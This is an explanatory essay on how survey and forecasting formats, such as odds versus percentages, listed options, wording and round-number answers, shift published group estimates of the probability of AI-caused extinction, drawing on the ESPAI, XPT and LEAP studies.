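# How the Format of a Survey or Vote Changes Group Estimates of AI Catastrophe

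## Group estimates of AI catastrophe and how a format can distort them

A group estimate of AI catastrophe is a single probability, such as 5%, that summarizes many people's views on whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or another global disaster. Researchers get these estimates from surveys of computer scientists, forecasting tournaments, expert panels and public polls. An individual's estimate is informally called p(doom). Elicitation means asking people for a probability using a set procedure. The elicitation format is everything about that procedure except the event itself: the answer scale, the wording, any examples, the question order, and whether respondents can see each other's answers.

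Published estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe run from well under 1% to over 90%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, cites the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99.99%, and the AMI Labs founder Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Group medians also differ widely. The median answer from the audience at a Harvard event fell in the 40–60% band, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), while AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a study he helped run in which the general public's median for human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop, when researchers changed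 how they asked.

Some of this spread may reflect disagreement about AI, and some may come from how the questions were asked. The difference matters to anyone using the figures, because better evidence about AI might settle a disagreement but will not correct distortions caused by a questionnaire.

Some of the disagreement is real. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they can't. Respondents who thought we can always switch off a misbehaving system tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated, and the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship programme,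 so the relative size of the clusters is poor evidence of how common each view is. Still, an answer scale alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern of beliefs.

### What a probability of extinction means

Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes that something will happen. They can't be calculated from past frequencies because AI has never caused human extinction. Decision theorists make the idea of subjective probability exact through betting. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if the event occurs and nothing if it doesn't. If the most a person would pay for it is $5 (leaving aside any taste or distaste for gambling), that person's probability is 5%.

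In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 article on errors in estimation, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman describe a subjective probability as the quantified opinion of an idealized person. Under this theory, two people can hold different probabilities for the same event without either being irrational. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a paper on the European Food Safety Authority's methods, explains that in practice people differ in how uncertain they are because their knowledge and experience differ.

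A bet on extinction is only a thought experiment, because nobody would be left to collect. A respondent's answer reports a belief, but it may also convey other things. Karger tells Rodriguez and Harris about Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said in an interview that she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%. Someone who would really pay $15 for that $100 ticket is not an optimist by most standards. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a similar gap in usage, where 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab but sounds like a safety alarm to people outside.

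### From many answers to one number

A group estimate also requires a pooling rule, a formula that combines many answers into one. The two most common are the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean, which is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, and the 65% answer accounts for 13 of those 16.2 percentage points. If the lowest answer were 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the median would still be 5% and the mean would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.

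Those five answers are invented, but the two results match a real survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered its main question on extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A headline could truthfully use either figure. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean also reflects how high the most worried minority's estimates are.

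That survey is the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts also ran in 2016 and 2022 among authors at leading AI conferences. Much of the other evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Over four months, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions) estimated risks to humanity and argued about them. Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public.

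A single pooled number doesn't show how uncertain each expert is or how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports LEAP's first results, found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. In the XPT, AI experts and superforecasters answered the same questions under the same definitions, yet the AI experts finished with a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the superforecasters with 0.38%. The format does not easily explain this eightfold gap, though it may have pushed both figures up or down.

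### How the asking gets into the answer

Psychologists have known for half a century that an irrelevant number can move an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The number on the wheel is called an anchor because people start from it and usually adjust too little.

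Framing is the broader phenomenon, in which people answer the same question differently when it is described differently. Another experiment in the same article shows this with probabilities. One group of subjects considered 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and for each named a value they thought had only a 10% chance of being on the wrong side of the truth. A second group received the first group's median values and stated the odds for each. Because this was the same question in reverse, the odds should have been 9 to 1, but the second group put them at 3 to 1.

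The true distances and quantities were on record, so the researchers could check calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that the first group had given a 10% chance turned out true 24% of the time. The second group gave an average of 34% to events that came true 26% of the time. People looked overconfident under the first procedure and too cautious under the second, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that calibration depends on how the probabilities are elicited. Anyone who describes AI experts as overconfident or timid therefore has to specify how the experts were asked.

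According to the article, people also tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of many possible events will. Subjects preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) over drawing one from a bag that was half red. A question can present an AI catastrophe as a series of events, in which someone builds a very capable system, the system escapes control and every defence fails. It can also present it as a set of separate dangers, such as engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control, any one of which would be enough. If the same tendency applies here, a question that spells out the series will draw answers that are too high, and a question that leaves respondents to add up the dangers will draw answers that are too low.

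Three features of a question can move a group estimate: the answer scale (a percentage, odds, or a choice of bands), the wording, and the severity and date of the event. Severity and date need special care because changing them often should change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of everyone then living within five years, the median was 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow. These estimates are consistent with each other, but quoting both as "the risk from AI" is misleading.

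Other people's views can influence respondents through answers that are visible during the exercise or numbers they heard long before it. Respondents can also feel pressure from the answers they expect others to give. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one researcher recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% in an earlier survey, probably an anonymous one, because reputable colleagues seemed likely to answer 10%. The researcher gave the 65% anyway, but nobody knows how many others lowered their answers.

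The remaining two routes, the pooling rule and who replies, change the group's number without changing anyone's mind. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took the 2023 survey. When Karger recruited for the XPT, three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and he suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. The missing sceptics would have lowered the superforecasters' figure and the missing worried experts would have raised the experts' figure, but nobody knows by how much.

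### Distortion, noise and learning

A distortion is a change in the reported group estimate caused by the format rather than by evidence about the event. People also give slightly different probabilities on different days, but this noise mostly cancels out in a large sample. For the ESPAI mean of 16.2%, the reported standard deviation of 23 points and the 1,321 answers imply a standard error of about 0.6 points. That figure covers only chance differences in who ended up in the sample. If the format pulls everyone's answer in the same direction, ten times as many respondents would give the same wrong number with a smaller margin of error.

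Not every change during an elicitation is a distortion, since people can learn something while they answer. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and revised her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure, he said, is around one in 50,000. Seeing a number changed her estimate, as in the wheel of fortune example, but the lightning figure was evidence of how rare such deaths are, while the number on the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. Karger added that he did not yet know whether reference figures help on average.

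Other people's estimates can be both evidence and anchor. A colleague's estimate of 20% is useful evidence if she has studied the matter, but much less so if she took the number from the same famous person I did. Tversky and Kahneman note that redundant sources lower accuracy while raising confidence. Agreement after discussion may therefore reflect learning or anchoring. If people learned from each other, that might show in their reasons or in how sure they claim to be. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* reports the result in its title from a study of risks to New Zealand bays. If the experts had merely conformed, they would more likely have become more certain.

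### Three tests

The cleanest way to detect a format effect is random assignment. Researchers randomly split one pool of people into groups, give each group a different format and compare the results. In a large enough sample, any clear difference then comes from the format. Grace and colleagues did this with many of their questions. The comparison between the Harvard audience and the AI researchers was not randomized. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists five likely reasons why its respondents' estimates were so much higher than the researchers': they had chosen to attend, they came from a different population, the question had an extra word in brackets, the answers came in bands, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Because all five differed at once, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gap. Even random assignment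 measures only the difference between two formats, not which of them, if either, is closer to the truth.

Checking estimates for coherence requires no experiment. If event A is part of event B, then A cannot be more likely than B. Extinction caused by AI by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI by 2100, which in turn cannot be more likely than extinction from any cause by 2100. If every member of a group follows this rule, the group's medians and means will too. (The means for non-overlapping causes add up to the mean for the total, but the medians need not.) When a narrower event gets the higher median, either some people gave incoherent estimates or, if different people answered the two questions, the format or chance differences between the groups produced the gap. Passing this test is little evidence that estimates are accurate. Tversky and Kahneman give the example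 of a gambler whose probabilities can be consistent with one another even though he wrongly believes that tails becomes more likely after every run of heads.

The remaining test is accuracy, which means comparing forecasts with what happened. It is the only one of the tests that can show which format is better, but no one can apply it directly to extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, the result barely separates the forecasters. Someone who put the risk at 1% gave survival a 99% chance, and someone who put it at one in a million gave survival a 99.9999% chance. The second chance of survival is only about 1.01 times the first, although the two estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 10,000.

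Researchers therefore use stand-ins with known rates. For example, an experimenter can ask about rare causes of death, such as lightning, in several formats and see which gives the most accurate answers. *Is expert opinion reliable when estimating transition probabilities?* compared physicians' estimates for the course of liver disease in Egypt with known rates, and the overestimates were most marked where the true probabilities were around 1% or lower. This would be a reason to lower expert estimates of AI extinction if the true risk were also that small, but experts disagree about how large it is.

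Short-run forecasts about AI are a closer stand-in in subject matter, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks a year of them against events. But it is hard to infer long-run accuracy from short-run results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the XPT participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Where the two camps make similar short-run forecasts, scoring those forecasts reveals little about which camp is right about extinction.

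## Asking for percentages or for odds

The 750,000-fold drop in the public's estimate of the chance of human extinction comes from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them about the same risks that the tournament's specialists and superforecasters estimated. Most of the graduates were from the UK or the US, according to a post Williams wrote with the institute.

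When the researchers asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%). In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he first wondered whether anyone had learned anything from the tournament, since random people on the internet gave similar answers.

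The researchers then surveyed the same graduates again with a different form. It listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). For each risk, respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million, lower than the listed chance of a newborn becoming president, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

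For extinction from any cause, a 5% chance (1 in 20) is 750,000 times as high as a 1-in-15-million chance. For extinction from AI alone, a 2% chance (1 in 50) is 600,000 times as high as a 1-in-30-million chance. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected 400 million deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance means about 530. A cost-benefit analysis could justify enormous spending against the first risk and almost none against the second.

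However, the ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The AI median was 40% of the all-cause median when the graduates gave percentages and 50% when they gave odds. The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals think, but the graduates seem to have kept a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers, even though their estimates of both fell by nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If so, a change of format may affect a ranking of risks much less than it affects the estimates themselves.

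Because the same people answered both forms, a difference between samples can't explain the drop. But the researchers did not randomly assign a control group to answer the percentage form twice, which would have shown how much of the drop came from being asked again. Some respondents may have taken the second request, with its list of rare events, as a hint that their first answers were too high.

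### The unit or the examples

The second form used odds instead of percentages and also included examples. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which change mattered more. The pseudonymous critic titotal thought the unit would matter even with very few examples. titotal argued that people usually see percentages for events with a fair chance of happening, such as a party winning an election, and odds for remote ones, such as winning the lottery. A 0.1% chance therefore feels low, while an equal 1-in-1,000 chance feels high, and someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" will write very different numbers depending on the unit. Another commenter thought the examples were the more likely cause, because a list of tiny probabilities is a strong anchor.

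Karger's explanation is closer to learning than to anchoring. He thinks most people can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000 because they seldom meet such unlikely events in daily life, and he expects examples from across the range of probabilities to improve their forecasts. If he is right, at least part of the drop in estimates was a gain in accuracy.

The graduates gave some very small numbers even when asked for percentages. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, by 2030, but 1% by 2050. They evidently used decimals when an event seemed remote enough, but many may have treated 1% as the smallest ordinary answer for later dates.

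A follow-up casts doubt on the odds answers too. When Karger's team removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents gave the lowest probability still on it. Karger isn't sure whether these people are badly miscalibrated or are trying to say that the risk is very low. Either way, their answers depended on where the researchers ended the list. If most respondents behaved like this, replacing a list that ends at 1 in 10 million with one that ends at 1 in 300,000 would raise the median about 33-fold without changing anyone's opinion.

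To separate the two causes, researchers would need a crossed design, in which they vary the unit and the examples independently and assign people to the combinations at random. One commenter sketched two of the four combinations, percentages with rare examples and odds with common ones. The full set would look like this:

| | Common examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 17% for rolling a five, 1% for dying in a car accident | 0.0003% for death by lightning, 0.00001% for becoming president |
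| "1 in X" | 1 in 6 for rolling a five, 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident | 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning, 1 in 10 million for becoming president |

The institute's follow-up asked for odds rather than percentages and added examples of rare events, which its original survey didn't have, so a complete test would also include each unit without examples.

Suppose that asking for percentages with common examples gave a median of 5%. Suppose also that switching only to odds lowered it tenfold, to 1 in 200, and switching only to rare examples lowered it a thousandfold, to 1 in 20,000. If the two effects were independent, they would multiply, so asking for odds with rare examples would give a median of about 1 in 200,000. A much lower median would mean that the two changes reinforce each other, which is plausible because 1 in 15 million is easier to write than 0.0000067%.

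Such an experiment would explain the drop but would not show which format to trust. To find that out, Karger wants to start with events whose rates are known, then move to questions where the known rate is only a partial guide, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person fifty years from now. In 2024 his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on how people forecast events of low and middling probability. Forecasts from the first few hundred people suggested that some formats give more accurate answers about rare events than others, though Karger did not know whether the result would hold up. The events of middling probability are important because any format that pushes all answers down will look accurate if every true answer is tiny.

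### Whether experts would move too

In the same 2024 interview, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the odds format with experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team but was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities. titotal agreed but replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, both groups would still have moved less than the public.

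If those hypothetical shifts applied to the tournament's figures for extinction caused by AI by 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. The experts' estimate would go from eight times the superforecasters' to slightly below it. There is no evidence that the shifts would be this large, but nobody can rule them out without a test.

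Superforecasters can write small percentages. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. But they earned their reputation on questions where skill with such small probabilities hardly affects the score. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Stating a probability of q when the true chance is p raises the average score by (q − p)². Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% is a tenfold error, yet it adds only 0.009² = 0.000081. Saying 50% when the truth is 53% adds 0.03² = 0.0009, about eleven times as much. A forecaster can therefore build an excellent record without learning to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 or one in a million.

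The argument resumed in late 2025, when the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticized a LEAP question and cited the 750,000-fold drop as a warning. Connacher Murphy, an author of LEAP's first report, replied that the criticism conflated a problem of measuring very low probabilities with framing in general, which is mainly about how a question is phrased. Murphy added that LEAP would run its own tests of framing and the elicitation environment and publish the results later. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of LEAP's ninth wave, held in May and June 2026, still gives the experts' risk estimates as percentages and reports no comparison with odds.

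In the meantime, Karger suggests that people who put these estimates into a model should add extra uncertainty. The added uncertainty does not make the risk negligible. Suppose someone thinks that 2% and 1 in 30 million are equally likely to be the right figure for AI. The average is almost exactly 1%, so this person should act on a 1% chance. To treat the danger as tiny, they would have to be nearly certain that the percentage answers were wrong.

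### Lists of options

Researchers can give respondents a list of outcomes and ask for the probability of each, instead of leaving a blank. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), showed that people who judge a set of events lean towards giving each event an equal probability. The answers therefore depend on how the list divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know, as they do with an anchor.

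Over five studies, they found the effect both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. This gives some support to both sides of the XPT dispute, because knowing a lot about AI should partly protect a respondent from the effect, but skill with probabilities doesn't guarantee protection.

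*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a simple model of the bias, in which a stated probability mixes a person's real belief with an equal share:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1/n)

Here n is the number of listed outcomes and w is the weight on equal shares. Suppose w is 0.2 and a respondent believes the chance of extinction is 1%. The respondent will answer 10.8% if the form lists two outcomes, 4.8% if it lists five, and 2.8% if it lists ten. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million will answer almost exactly 10%, 4% and 2%. These two people's answers differ by only 0.8 percentage points on every form, although their beliefs differ by a factor of 10,000.

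An analyst who knew w could calculate a person's belief from their answer. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that anchoring persisted even with careful questionnaire design and proposed model-based corrections of this sort. For extinction, a small error in w could make the correction badly wrong. If the analyst took w to be 0.19 instead of 0.2 in the five-outcome example, the person who believes the chance is one in a million would appear to believe it is about 0.25%, which is 2,500 times too high.

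Wording can suggest a partition even without a printed list. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week may think of two cases, hotter or not, and start from 1/2. People asked which day will be hottest may compare seven days and start from 1/7. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, by Ding and Feldman, reports a replication of 2003 experiments on this effect. They judged it mostly successful, though the effects were weaker, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. A yes-or-no question about extinction could likewise lead respondents to start near 50% and adjust down too little, which may be another reason the graduates' percentages were so high.

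The LEAP question that *A major flaw* criticizes is also open to this effect. Panellists consider three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, and the institute reports a probability that each will be the best match. An equal split would give each scenario a third. The post objects that even the slow scenario includes a good deal of progress, so people who expect near-stagnation find no option that describes their view. Murphy answered that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that adding scenarios makes a survey more tiring and the answers worse. Both points are reasonable, but the only way to measure how much the choice of scenarios affects the answers is to give a random half of the panel a version that adds a stagnation scenario.

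A list of percentages is slightly different, since the options are possible answers rather than possible events, but unsure respondents may still treat every option as equally reasonable. One survey about existential catastrophe from AI offered 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. A critic who had run another survey, which simply asked for a probability, objected that so many fine gradations at the low end made low answers seem normal. The low options also came first, and the critic had to scroll through three pages to reach 65%, but doubted that the order mattered much.

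Someone who ticked one of those 33 options at random would choose a figure below 10% about 42% of the time, compared with about 10% of the time on an even scale from 0% to 100%. An even list can also distort answers. If the options go up in steps of five percentage points, a respondent who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 must choose between 0% and 5%, which is 50 times too high. If there is one option for each factor of ten, almost the whole list falls below 10%. Whoever writes the list, including one with broad bands like those in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, has to guess where the answers belong. To measure the effect of that guess, researchers could give a random half of the respondents a mirror image of the 33-option list, with fourteen options above 90% and two below 10%.

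### Round numbers

A blank box avoids these problems, but people tend to fill it with round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, which statisticians call heaping. Heaping may have contributed to the gap between the percentage and odds answers, because 1% is the lowest of the familiar round percentages, while 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million are just as round as 1 in 100. A graduate who thought the chance was about 0.2% could easily have rounded it up fivefold to 1% when asked for a percentage, but not when asked for odds.

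Heaping also limits what a change in a median can show. In LEAP's ninth wave, the experts' medians for an AI catastrophe were 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold. But if nearly everyone answers 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%, the larger of two medians will almost always be 1, 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 times the smaller. A reported fivefold difference could then reflect any underlying ratio from about 3.5 to 7.

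One reader of the XPT announcement noticed that the confidence intervals around the medians were surprisingly narrow for people who disagreed so widely. Another explained that a median's precision depends on how many answers lie close to it, not on how far apart the extremes are, and that rounding probably piles answers up in one place. Suppose 100 people reply, with 42 answering below 5%, 20 answering exactly 5% and 38 answering above it. The median is 5%. If seven of the people above 5% switched to 1%, the median would still be 5%. If nine switched, it would fall to the next answer anyone gave below 5%, perhaps 3% or 2%. Whether a median stays at 5% or suddenly falls to 2% from one survey to the next is therefore weak evidence of how many people have changed their minds.

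## Question wording in the surveys of AI researchers

Every direct question about extinction in ESPAI, the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, asks for a percentage, so the survey can't show how researchers would respond to a different answer scale. It is better suited to testing the effect of wording, because its organizers randomly assign different versions of many questions.

The largest round that Grace and colleagues report took place in October 2023. They contacted everyone they could reach who had published the previous year in one of six leading AI venues, up from two venues in 2022, and 2,778 people took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, also mentions a 2024 round. The *FAQ* appeared soon after a journal published the 2023 results in October 2025, and it described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

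The survey has far more questions than most people would answer in the 16 minutes it typically takes, so each respondent sees only some of them. Only about a quarter of respondents answered a question about extinction within 100 years, because the others received a different version. Some readers mistakenly concluded that the others had skipped the question.

### Four questions about extinction

All respondents first answered a broad question. They were asked to assume that there will at some point be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

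At the end of the survey, each respondent received one of three more direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this, and a quarter gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. The remaining quarter received the first question with "within the next 100 years" added.

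| Question (2023) | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

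AI Impacts describes the four sets of answers as similar. Their medians are similar, but the highest mean is more than double the lowest.

The five-outcome question's mean of 9.0% is oddly low. Nearly everyone who answered a direct question had also answered this one, and "extremely bad" presumably covers extinction, permanent disempowerment and some other disasters. The question is also conditional on very capable AI existing, which should make an AI catastrophe more likely. The mean should therefore be higher than 16.2%.

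Since the two medians agree, the difference must come mainly from people with high estimates. On the five-outcome question, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome 25% or more. On the first direct question, at least a quarter gave 19% or more. A likely reason is that anyone who puts 50% on an extremely bad outcome in the five-outcome question has to fit every other future into the remaining half, including good ones they also believe in, while the direct question only requires one number. A general tendency to divide probability equally can't fully explain the difference, because it would also have raised the median on the direct question. Another possible reason is that some respondents don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad.

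Earlier rounds gave similar results. In 2022, about 150 people answered each of the first two direct questions. The means were 15.7% for AI advances and 20.5% for loss of control, and the medians were 5% and 10%, the same as in 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues is the exception. Grace and colleagues give its median for an extremely bad outcome as 2%. Zhang's team had reworded many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, and the forum post *2022 AI expert survey results* warned against direct comparison for this reason. A member of Zhang's team replied that people who had also taken part in 2016 received the original wording again. For everyone else, the lower figure could be due to the new definition as easily as to a change of opinion.

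### When a part seems likelier than the whole

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Terrorists might use AI to design a virus, or a government might use it to subjugate everyone permanently. In another part of the 2023 survey, 73% of respondents said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserves substantial or extreme concern, and the same share said this about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The loss-of-control question describes a narrower event than the question about AI advances in general, so it should have drawn lower answers, but it drew higher ones.

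Respondents were randomly assigned to one of the two questions, so the loss-of-control group is unlikely to have been much more worried to begin with. The two means differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points based on the reported standard deviations and sample sizes. If wording had no effect, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap was 4.8 points in the same direction. It is weak evidence on its own because so few people responded, but it makes chance an even less likely explanation for the 2023 gap.

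The doubling of the median overstates the effect of asking about loss of control. In the loss-of-control group, 51% answered 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked about AI advances in general. Answers cluster at 5% and 10%, so this difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The 100-year limit had a larger effect by this measure, cutting the share who answered 10% or more from 47% to 41%, but the median stayed at 5%.

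Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers an explanation for the reversal. According to this theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the case for it seems to the person judging it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

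where s(A) is the support for A as described. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, the theory adds the condition that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the possibilities can increase their total support, because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes those cases easier to imagine. A single part can therefore have more support than the whole, but it won't necessarily.

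Suppose a researcher's support is 80 for "nothing of the kind happens", 16 for "AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment", 20 for "inability to control AI causes it" and 6 for all the other ways AI could cause it. The condition holds because 16 is less than 20 + 6. If support for the alternative stays at 80 whichever question the researcher sees, the judged probability is 16/96, or about 17%, for AI advances and 20/100, or 20%, for loss of control. These probabilities are close to the two means in the survey.

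Tversky and Kahneman found a reversal like this in 1983. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although every flood that fit the second description would also fit the first. The earthquake supplies a reason for the flood, and the phrase "human inability to control" may supply a reason for extinction.

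Some researchers may have misread the question. It asked for the probability of "human inability to control" AI causing extinction, and a hurried respondent could take the inability as given and estimate only how likely it is to end in disaster. That probability is usually higher, and a few such misreadings could account for a gap of three points.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. A random half of respondents would answer a question about extinction from AI advances "whether through loss of control, deliberate misuse or any other cause", and the other half would answer the same question without the quoted phrase. Both versions describe the same event. Support theory predicts higher answers to the longer version, while the misreading explanation predicts no difference.

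The reversal also weakens an inference that AI Impacts uses to defend the survey. It reasons that if some respondents give at least 5% to extinction within 100 years, and others give at least 5% to a more specific version of the problem, then the group as a whole puts the overall risk at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, the loss-of-control median of 10% implies an overall risk of at least 10%, but the researchers who were asked about the overall risk gave a median of 5%. The answers are not coherent enough to support the inference, which shows only what a coherent group ought to believe.

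These results don't establish which wording is better. People asked about AI advances in general may forget some of the ways things could go wrong, which would make 16.2% too low, but 19.4% would be too high if asking about loss of control makes that outcome too easy to picture, as it may.

### Tasks, occupations and dates

Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will outperform people. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when the same will be true of every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

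An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and concern what will be feasible rather than what employers will adopt. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than full automation of tasks. But the forecasts put it 69 years later in the 2023 survey, 104 years later in the 2022 survey, and more than 60 years later in the 2016 survey.

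Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point out that the two sets of questions differ in more than one word. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had already forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Some respondents may also have been thinking about adoption despite the instructions, or may have considered physical work only when they read about jobs.

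The warm-up questions seem to me a likely cause, and support theory suggests how they would work.

Thinking of a job that will take a long time to automate brings obstacles to mind, which adds support for "not yet". Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, with 91 mentions, followed by science and healthcare. The organizers could test whether the warm-up questions have this effect by giving them to only half of the people who go on to forecast full automation.

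The survey also varied how it asked for dates. Half the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated a probability for each. Both formats describe the same curve of probability rising over time, so the results should match. But for machines that can do every task, respondents who estimated years put a 50% chance at 17 years, while those who estimated probabilities put it at 34.

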